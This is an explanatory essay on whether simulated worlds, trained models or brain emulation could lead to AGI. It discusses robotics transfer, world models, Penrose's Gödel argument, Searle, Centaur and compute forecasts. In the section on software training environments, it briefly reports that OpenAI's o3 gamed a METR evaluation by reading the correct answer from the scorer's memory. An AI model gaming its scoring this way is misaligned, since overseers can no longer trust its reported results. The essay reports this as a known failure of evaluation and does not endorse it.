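Engineers could measure the friction more carefully, but there are always other errors. Domain randomisation avoids the need for one accurate simulation by training in many inaccurate ones. Let ξ stand for a set of physical values, such as friction, weight and the delay in each motor, and let *R*(π, ξ) be the reward that a way of behaving π earns in a simulation with those values. Ordinary training looks for the π that does best for one ξ. Domain randomisation draws a new ξ for each practice run and looks for the π with the highest average:

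average of *R*(π, ξ) over many random ξ.

If friction varies from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, the agent can't rely on a grip suited to only one value. It has to use a grip that works throughout the range, or notice how the cube slips in the first second and adjust. The real world, where friction might be 0.6, is then just one more variation. An agent with memory can learn to adjust its grip much as AdA learned to work out the rules of a new game.

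OpenAI tested this in 2018 with a human-like robot hand that had to keep turning a block to new positions. After training only in randomised simulations, the real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero when the simulations were not randomised. A year later the same hand could solve a Rubik's Cube, with an ordinary program choosing the moves, but it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

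The method works best for errors that engineers can anticipate. If the simulator can't represent a cube that bends, varying the cube's weight won't help much. Varying properties over very wide ranges also makes the task harder to learn and the agent overly cautious.

Nobody has shown how well skills learned in Genie 4 transfer to real robots. Google DeepMind has used it to generate video of a robot following a plan, but, as Popular AI notes, a convincing video doesn't establish that a real machine could learn dependable movement from it. The company has not published a test comparing Genie 4's physics with real-world measurements. Commenting on SIMA 2, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, said reality is both harder and easier than video games, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

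### Software as a simulated world

The simulated worlds that now matter most for AI are software environments with no simulated physics. In a typical one, a language model gets a command line and a copy of a real program with a known bug. It reads and edits files, and runs the program to see what happens. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is fixed. If they pass, training makes the model more likely to act that way again. Other environments imitate office work, with email, spreadsheets, web pages and sometimes a second language model that plays a customer or colleague.

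In July 2025, the research group Agentica and the company Together AI trained an open model on about 4,500 software tasks. Its success rate on 500 other tasks rose from about 23% to 42%. AI companies have invested heavily in this approach. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments for such training within a year.

These worlds simulate only a few details, but they do so exactly. A file in a practice environment behaves like any other file, so the software itself has almost no sim-to-real gap. There is a gap in everything around the software, because real jobs come with vague instructions, colleagues who disagree, and consequences that appear months later, and a test that takes a few minutes to run doesn't measure how an agent handles any of these.

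Agents exploit errors here too, usually in the scoring. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster version of a program. In one attempt, the model searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead of computing it.

Models trained in software environments have much broader skills than XLand's agents, partly because they had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code. This fits Silver and Sutton's account, in which human data made AI general and experience lets it discover things for itself. It is weaker support for the idea that a simulated world could produce general intelligence without human data.

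### Which kinds of fidelity matter?

A simulated world can be faithful in one respect and crude in another.

| | XLand | Genie 4 | Software environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual realism | Low | High | Not needed |
| Physical accuracy | Rough | Plausible, but not measured | None |
| Consistency over time | Exact | About a minute, with drift | Exact |
| Variety of tasks | Millions, all of a similar kind | Many scenes, fewer kinds of action | Wide |
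| Other agents | Agents trained in the same world | Unreliable | Sometimes language models |

**Visual realism** seems to matter least. SIMA 2 learned from games, some of them cartoonish, and could then navigate lifelike scenes in Genie 3. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic colours and textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

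**Physical accuracy** matters for skills that depend on contact and force, such as turning a block in one hand. Randomisation reduces the accuracy a simulator needs, but some is still necessary. An agent can learn to plan a route or fix a program with rough physics or none.

An agent can learn long tasks only in a world that stays **consistent over time**. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside several learned versions of Minecraft. The person could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's version but only five in the best earlier one, which soon filled the scene with structures the player had never built. But Dreamer 4's world model generates each frame from only the last 9.6 seconds. An agent can't learn to hide something and come back for it an hour later if the world has no record of where it was. Programmed worlds don't have this problem, because they store the position of every object.

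**Variety of tasks** seems to matter most for general ability, as the contrast between AlphaZero and AdA suggests. But the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. XLand's 3.4 million tasks involved a few kinds of object, whereas a few thousand faults in real programs can involve anything from databases to tax rules.

**Realistic other agents** matter for negotiation, teaching, deception and most paid work. Agents that compete can keep making the world harder for each other, as the hide-and-seek players did, but they needn't become anything like people. Language models are more convincing substitutes for people. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025) describes a company that released 1,000 agents based on language models into Minecraft and watched group behaviour develop. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell wrote that the work seemed like a possible route to AGI.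 But language models learned how people behave from human writing, so an agent trained in a world full of them is still partly learning from human data.

### Does AGI need a model of the physical world?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they lack the sense of how the physical world works that people and animals acquire in infancy by watching and acting. Without it, he says, they can't reliably plan or predict the results of their actions. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

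One of his arguments compares quantities of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of information through the optic nerves at about two million bytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough.

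The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, so a byte of vision usually carries much less new information than a byte of text. Children who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent. But they explore the world by touch and movement, so their example doesn't show that a mind could become generally intelligent without physical experience.

LeCun doesn't want world models like Genie, either. He thinks it is wasteful to predict every leaf on a tree. His alternative uses an encoder *E*, which turns an image into a short summary, and a predictor *P*, which works only with summaries:

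*P*(*E*(image now), action) ≈ *E*(image later).

The encoder can drop unpredictable details. In 2025 Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time.

Those who think text, code and tools are enough can reply that a model may learn how the world works from descriptions of it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers changed that record, its choice of moves changed to match. But what a network learns this way can be unreliable. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on the turns New York taxis make. It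 gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, the network's accuracy fell to 67%.

The SIMA Team's results partly support each side. Before any training on games, two versions of Gemini succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, even after the researchers had worked hard on the instructions. Learning from text and images had not taught them to act. But after training on recorded play, a version of the same model came close to human players and could follow instructions in languages it had not encountered in a game. The model seems to have already had much of the knowledge of the world it needed, but lacked practice in using it.

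Whether LeCun is right about AGI therefore depends on which tasks AGI has to cover. An agent that only has to write software, prove theorems or run an office can probably learn from text, code and tools, and such agents already do much of this work. An agent that has to match an electrician or a nurse needs to predict what will happen when it pulls a cable or lifts a patient, and written descriptions leave out most of that. It would need some kind of physical world model, but V-JEPA 2 suggests it could learn one mostly from ordinary video, without a photorealistic simulation.

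## Could any simulation fail in principle, however detailed?

Better scanners, faster computers and richer virtual worlds would remove many of the obstacles to reaching AGI by simulation, but some critics think the approach would still fail. They argue that no computer can do what a brain does, that nobody could ever find the right program, or that the right program would not be a mind.

Sandberg and Bostrom base the case for emulation on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics offers* makes the similar claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose defining equations we know. Nobody has proved the thesis. If it is true, some program would reproduce what a brain does,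 but that program might take far too long to run.

### Chaos and noise

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its state grow rapidly. The argument from chaos runs like this:

1. Brains are chaotic.
2. No scan can record a brain's state perfectly.
3. So a copy's activity will soon diverge from the original's.
4. A copy that diverges from the original has failed.

There is good evidence that brains amplify very small events. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation of 3.5 million neurons, with a small column of tissue for each of the 34 areas in one hemisphere. The researchers ran it twice with the same random numbers, but in one run they made a single neuron in the visual cortex fire one extra time. Within 50 milliseconds, the pattern of spikes differed between the two runs in every area. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to make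 single neurons fire in living mice (*Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*). Firing briefly increased in about 15% of the neighbouring neurons they recorded.

A better scan would delay the divergence only slightly. Suppose errors double every 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a billion then grows as large as the measured value itself after about 30 doublings, or 300 milliseconds. A scan a thousand times as accurate would delay this by ten doublings, or 100 milliseconds.

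The weak step is the claim that a diverging copy has failed. One extra spike would have changed the original brain's later activity too, but nobody would say it had become a different person's brain. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it can produce a realistic year of Paris weather. As AI Impacts points out, the statistics of a chaotic motion may be predictable even when the motion is not. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that a copy behave as the original might have.

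Chaos makes it impossible to use a simulated copy of a person to predict exactly what that person will do. It doesn't prevent a simulation from having human-level ability or behaving like a typical human, and it probably doesn't prevent a good copy of one person either. People keep their memories and character through decades of noisy brain activity, so these must depend on features of the brain that the noise leaves mostly intact. A copy might order a different meal than the original would have, but it should still recognise the original's sister.

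### Penrose and mathematical insight

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain obeys physical laws but denies that a computer can simulate all of them. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every theorem. For any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence *G*(*F*) that means, roughly, "*F* cannot prove this sentence". *F* can't prove it, so it is true. Penrose's argument, somewhat simplified, is:

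1. Suppose some program *F* captures everything that human mathematicians can recognise as true.
2. If *F* is consistent, *G*(*F*) is true but *F* can't prove it.
3. Mathematicians can see that *G*(*F*) is true.
4. So *F* doesn't capture everything they can recognise, and neither does any other program.

If this argument is sound, no digital computer could match human mathematicians' abilities in every respect, whether its builders copied a brain or trained an agent. Penrose concluded that the brain must use undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics operates in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

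Most logicians reject the claim that mathematicians can see that *G*(*F*) is true. What they can see is that *if F is consistent*, then *G*(*F*) is true, and *F* can prove that as well:

*F* proves: Con(*F*) → *G*(*F*),

where Con(*F*) means that *F* is consistent. To go further than *F*, the mathematicians would have to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to be a program as complicated as human mathematical thought, and nobody could check it for contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Good mathematicians have also trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

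Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument is about what they would accept after careful reflection. He also offered a second version, which assumes that mathematicians know their own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a computer. If he is right, the contradiction gives no reason to reject the idea that mathematicians reason computationally.

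The physics is also doubtful. Quantum effects in the brain wouldn't be enough for Penrose's conclusion, because computers can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly. He needs a new theory in which nature does something uncomputable, and no experiment has found evidence for such a theory. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the relevant quantum states in microtubules would last no more than about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, about ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions, but their own estimate of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds is still well below the millisecond or so that a spike lasts.

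AI systems proved several major theorems in 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using software that checks every step. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a surprisingly fast method for a famous logic problem.

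These results show that a program running on ordinary chips can do mathematics that people had failed to do for generations. They don't refute Penrose's argument, because a proof that software can check is a derivation within a fixed formal system. A computer that listed every possible derivation would eventually reach it, and Penrose never denied that. His claim is about truths that can't be proved in whatever system the computer uses. It is hard to see how an AI proof could test this claim, since a program can also construct *G*(*F*) for any system it is given and add it as a new axiom.

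For AGI, the results a machine can produce matter more than the unresolved questions of logic. Mathematicians spend nearly all their time proving things from standard axioms, so a machine that could do only that could still do almost all of their work.

### Turing's Wager

Turing challenged people to work out the rules of his small Manchester program from its answers, and he thought a thousand years would not be enough. This challenge is now called Turing's Wager. The brain is far more complicated than the program, so it seems nobody could work out the brain's rules either.

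Even if each of the program's 1,000 units of storage held a single binary digit, there would be 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, possible programs, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Any finite set of answers would also fit many different programs, some of which would give different next answers.

This is mainly a problem for attempts to copy a particular mind from its behaviour alone. It matters less for AGI, because a system can give good answers without following the same rules as a person. Turing also had no reason to make his program easy to guess, whereas people's behaviour has many patterns that others learn to predict.

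Looking inside a system can make the problem much easier. An engineer with access to the Manchester computer's memory could have settled the matter with 1,000 readings. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, agree that brain recordings narrow the search, and that supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations a second. But they think a complete mathematical description of the brain is still far off, because somebody has to come up with the candidates, and abilities such as recognising faces or understanding language are very hard to put into equations. Three of the most common search terms in their database of equations for brain processes are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", which nobody has managed to describe mathematically.

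However, an emulation needs rules for neurons and synapses, not an equation for morality, and researchers can study many of these rules separately. Suppose a brain has 100 types of neuron and there are 1,000 candidate rules for each. Someone who could test each type on its own would need at most 100,000 tests, rather than having to search the 1,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>300</sup>, combinations they would face if they could observe only the whole brain's behaviour. Measuring the parts is still very difficult, especially how synapses learn, but that is a practical problem. Thwaites and colleagues themselves conclude from the wager that modelling the brain is time-consuming, not impossible.

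### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

Modern AI systems learn from human behaviour, mostly as text. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that such learning can't lead to human-like or human-level intelligence in any realistic amount of time. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia.

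Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, below some maximum size, that does slightly better than chance:

probability that *A*(*s*) is human-like ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε.

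Here |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours, |*B<sub>s</sub>*| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. For example, if people might do any of 5 things out of 100, a random guess is right 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that by a little, and she doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

The proof that this is intractable works by contradiction:

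1. Computer scientists already know of an intractable problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples with yes-or-no answers and a promise that either some small, efficient program gets every answer right, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones.
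3. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, it almost certainly would not.
4. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems are "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them properly.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the proof. The proof begins with *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but the step that borrows examples from Perfect-vs-Chance works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those artificial examples, in which case the proof would not reach a contradiction.

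Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with another task. The same proof would show that no program can learn to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although programs learned to do this years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

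People follow the rules of chess when they play it and the rules of grammar when they speak, so their behaviour is not arbitrary. A learning method can be good at finding such regularities even if it fails on most conceivable data. Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption whose output is designed to look random. Guerzhoy answers that the data might then include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. If the data left out the steps and a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but that would be weak evidence about ordinary human thought.

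The theorem also proves less than the word "intractable" suggests. Van Rooij and colleagues use the word to mean NP-hard, which puts the problem in a class for which most experts believe there is no efficient general method. They infer that learning to be human-like would take astronomical resources. The logic problem that Claude solved faster than expected is also NP-hard, and many experts had assumed that solving it must take exponential time. That assumption was wrong, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so we can't infer from NP-hardness alone how quickly the resources needed for learning would grow.

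Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved it. Even a repaired theorem would apply only to attempts to reproduce typical human behaviour from examples of that behaviour, whereas an emulation would also use measurements from inside the brain. AGI needs good answers, not necessarily human ones, and a system can learn to prove theorems or fix software by checking whether its attempts work.

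### A simulated storm

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. He thought that understanding, like rain, depends on the physical powers of the thing that produces it. If so, a program that simulates a brain doesn't understand anything.

Searle's best-known example is the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rulebook and room, and philosophers still disagree about this.

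The argument doesn't limit what a simulation can do, since the room gives excellent answers by assumption. A storm's effects require water, but the result of a calculation is information, which can be the same in any material. If a laptop simulates an old pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the answer is 42, which is just as useful as the real calculator's answer. The same is true of proofs, diagnoses and chess moves. Even physical work needs only the right signals from the brain, which a simulation could send to a robot's motors.

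Searle's point matters much more to someone who hopes to survive as a copy. The copy might have all of that person's memories and habits and insist that it was conscious, but if Searle is right, it would have no experiences. No test of its behaviour could show whether it was conscious.

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) similarly separates intelligence from consciousness, but for different reasons. Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, argues that software can't be conscious because anyone can copy it, reset it or run it again, while a living thing changes irreversibly and has no backup. Belrose sets no limit on how intelligent software might become, though, and thinks AI could colonise galaxies without us.

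### Do minds have separable levels?

Emulation works for computers because engineers designed them in levels that can be copied separately. A writer in The New Atlantis gives the example of a Turing machine whose tape could store symbols as magnetic marks or patches of paint without affecting the program.

Nobody designed the brain, so it may have no such boundary. A neuron's chemistry, shape and electrical activity affect one another, and evolution could have used any of them. If every level depends on details of the level below, no level can be copied alone. The objection applies to all three targets, but most strongly to a copy of one person.

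A writer in The New Atlantis leaves open whether small errors in a simulation would disappear as noise or accumulate into wildly different behaviour, as they can when a processor makes occasional mistakes. A physicist replied in the comments that a computer can simulate a jet engine even though a jet engine isn't a computer. The physicist added that the brain also obeys physical laws, and that neurons are so noisy that exact biological detail can't matter. The writer answered that nobody knows which details are noise.

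The physicist has the stronger argument about what is possible in principle. If no higher level is separable, a simulation can always model a lower one, so the objection rules out every simulation only if even the lowest level is uncomputable, as Penrose believes. But simulating a brain down to single molecules would take about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, some 10<sup>22</sup> times the peak speed of the largest AI data centres. Without a usable scale separation, emulation would therefore be hopeless in practice.

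Separation needn't be perfect, however. A model that leaves out some chemistry may lose a little accuracy without failing completely, and simple models of fly neurons have correctly predicted which cells take part in feeding. Experiments will have to show whether something similar holds for human thought. Shores (2011) suggests in *Misbehaving Machines* that work on emulation could help philosophers because the technology's success depends on philosophical assumptions.

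### Does thinking need a living body?

The philosopher Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's chemical signals are too complex, too slow and too closely tied to the rest of the body to reduce to a computer's yes-or-no logic. Olkowski draws on the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, who trace basic emotions such as fear, rage and care to the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain. On this view, conscious experience starts with feelings that arise in the body, and the cortex adds detail, so simulating the cortex alone would leave out those feelings.

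Although computers use yes-or-no logic, they can represent smoothly varying quantities with numbers stored as binary digits. Sixteen binary digits can distinguish 65,536 levels of a hormone, probably far more than any cell can. Slow signals also need less computing than fast ones.

The evidence about emotion is a good reason for an emulation to include the brainstem and a body with something like hunger, pain and tiredness. Without these, a model would not behave like a typical person, and a copy of a particular person might seem badly disturbed. But a simulated body can supply such signals.

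A more radical version of the objection is that thinking is part of how a living thing keeps itself alive. A simulated animal has no real metabolism and can't really die, so nothing is at stake for it. A programmer could give the animal an energy supply to maintain, and delete the animal if the supply runs out. It might then look for food as urgently as a real animal does. Critics would say its hunger was no more real than Searle's rain, but that is again an objection about experience, not ability.

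Some abilities may still be hard to acquire without a body. People learn what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, and they often judge danger by how they feel. However, people paralysed from the neck down lose most sensation and control of their bodies but remain generally intelligent. This suggests that a copied adult brain could think well with a fairly crude body. It doesn't show that a mind could develop without a body, because paralysed people's brains still receive hormones and some signals from internal organs, and most of these people had years of normal movement first.

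## Does the progress of trained AI models make brain simulation unnecessary?

Copying a brain now looks unnecessary for reaching AGI, and probably too slow. AI models with no biological detail already match or exceed experts on many cognitive tasks, while even a fairly optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. The remaining case for emulation as a route to AGI is that trained models may still lack something brains have, such as the ability to learn throughout life.

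### What trained models imply about fidelity

A unit in a trained network multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. It has no spikes, dendrites or neuromodulators. The design descends from a 1943 model of the neuron by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" and says real nervous systems aren't wired like that.

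Yet networks of such units write software and solve difficult mathematics problems. This is strong evidence that human-level ability at such tasks doesn't require a faithful model of a brain. It is weaker evidence that a machine could reach that ability without relying on brains at all, because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

The progress of trained AI models also gives little evidence about which details a brain copy could leave out. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscles. But a bird still needs its feathers to fly. Similarly, a circuit that evolved to use its dendrites may stop working without them, even if engineers can build a different network that works without any.

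### What people still do better

The clearest remaining difference between people and AI models is that people learn on the job for years without a separate training phase, while most models have fixed weights once they are in use. Further training can change the weights, but it may damage older skills. For example, SIMA 2's science score fell by almost a fifth after the model was trained on games.

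People also learn from far fewer words than AI models do. A thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also learn from sight, touch and other people, and evolution has prepared their brains to learn. A trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Researchers disagree about how much this short-term learning can close the gap in continual learning.

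Some investors are funding work to close this gap. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about a fifth of it from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026)). The company wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build AI that learns continuously on far less power, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

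Even if continual learning is the missing ability, AGI may not need biological detail. Brains learn through a particular set of molecules, but nobody has shown that continual learning requires them. Emulation would also be a slow way to get this ability, because the brain's learning rules are hard to measure.

### A lifetime of thinking compared with a training run

Carlsmith's best guess is that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain reaches adulthood after roughly

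10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Cotra's 2020 report used this calculation for another of its six anchors, with a weight of only 5%.

Anthropic's chief science officer reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), this figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there adds that the largest models may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

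| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Thirty years of a brain, at Carlsmith's best guess | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Thirty years of a brain, across Carlsmith's main range | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Thirty years of an event-driven brain emulation | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The Llama figure assumes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a standard rule of thumb. The figure in the last row is the 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s that an emulation with five-compartment neurons would need, multiplied by 10<sup>9</sup> seconds.

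By Carlsmith's best guess, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP equals a hundred lifetimes, or 3,000 years, of human thought. This is far less than the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP that Cotra estimated for rerunning evolution. The comparison suggests that raising an emulated infant to adulthood would take more computing than training most of these Claude models. Scanning an adult brain would avoid that computation because the brain has already done its learning.

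The comparison can't show that brains learn a hundred times as efficiently as AI models. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, so 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could equal anywhere from one to ten thousand lifetimes of brain activity. A person and a model also end up with different abilities. A language model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry and use forty languages, which no thirty-year-old can do, but it hasn't learned to ride a bicycle.

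Both sides of the comparison also leave out earlier work. The training budget excludes the experiments and failed runs that taught engineers how to train the model, and the brain's total excludes the evolution that produced its structure and learning rules. Evolution can't have set each synapse individually, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to describe 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. But good structure and learning rules could still save a learner an enormous amount of computation.

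The amount of computing used to train a model also depends on the methods of its time. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven the growth in capabilities in recent years more than extra computing has. If so, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is not a fixed requirement.

### Does a model that predicts people think like one?

Most AI developers want correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them. A few researchers have instead tried to train models that behave like typical people, mistakes included, without copying any part of a brain.

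The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They collected 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, and rewrote them as text. Some 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices in these experiments. To predict each choice, the researchers trained a set of extra parameters, equal to 0.15% of Llama's original number, and left the original ones unchanged. Training took about five days on a single chip.

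They then tested Centaur on people whose data it hadn't seen. In all but one experiment, it beat the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Its average score was equivalent to giving a 64% probability to the choice each person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier when a model is given their earlier ones. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play three of the tasks using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one, where players choose between two uncertain options, it explored the less familiar option about as much as people do. In another, its simulated players varied in strategy much as real ones did, so it had learned more than the behaviour of an average person.

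Centaur also predicted people's choices in experiments that differed from those in its training data. That data included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur could predict choices in a version about magic carpets. It did better than Llama on questions from a law school admission test, although its training data included no studies of logical reasoning. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing the treasure task better than Llama's did, though it had not been trained on brain data.

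These tests are much harder than repeating familiar data, but they don't show that Centaur works the way a mind does. A brain and a network may both track which option has led to rewards, so one could help predict the other even if they calculate this differently.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". It also notes that the researchers first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition but made a weaker claim in the 2025 *Nature* paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching human behaviour shows that a model shares its causes, and recommends examining the training data closely.

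Tests outside the usual range of human behaviour support the critics. In 2025 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could repeat lists of up to 256 digits. People manage about seven, so a model with a human-like short-term memory should have failed. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to always give the same answer, Centaur often still predicted the choices of people who had read the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task.

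Centaur is therefore a simulation in the narrow sense, and a good one for short experiments in text. A psychologist could use it to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, or to find patterns that existing theories miss. But it can't learn over months as a person does. Its success also doesn't help much with AGI, because predicting people's mistakes is a different skill from avoiding them.

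### When might a human emulation exist?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made one of the first numerical forecasts. It assumes that emulation needs four things: enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a scanner that can handle a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. A computer drew random values for each and recorded when the last requirement was met. It did this 100,000 times, using these assumptions:

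- The necessary detail is most likely around the level of ion channels and voltages, give or take a level.
- The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
- Serious work on whole-brain scanning starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about ten years, with a wide margin.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time but is much less predictable.
- Computing gets cheaper along a curve that eventually levels off.

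If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50% chance of it arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance before 2040. Half of the successful runs reach emulation between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of all runs, computers never become good enough for emulation. With a different set of data on past computer prices, that share rises to 51%, although the median date for the successful runs is only five years earlier, in 2059.

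Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect "the author's own guesses", and some of those guesses now look wrong. Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. By 2026, 10,000 to 40,000 H100s might be enough to run an emulation. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is $300 million to $1.2 billion, close to the top of the assumed budget. The measurements are much further behind, so scanning or neuroscience now seems more likely to come last. In that case, the field could appear stuck for decades and then have a breakthrough with little warning, when computers were already cheap enough to run many copies at once.

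Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years if someone invests about $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests that about $1 billion could produce a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions a human one by the late 2040s. He allows for costs ten times as high and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could push the human emulation to the end of the century.

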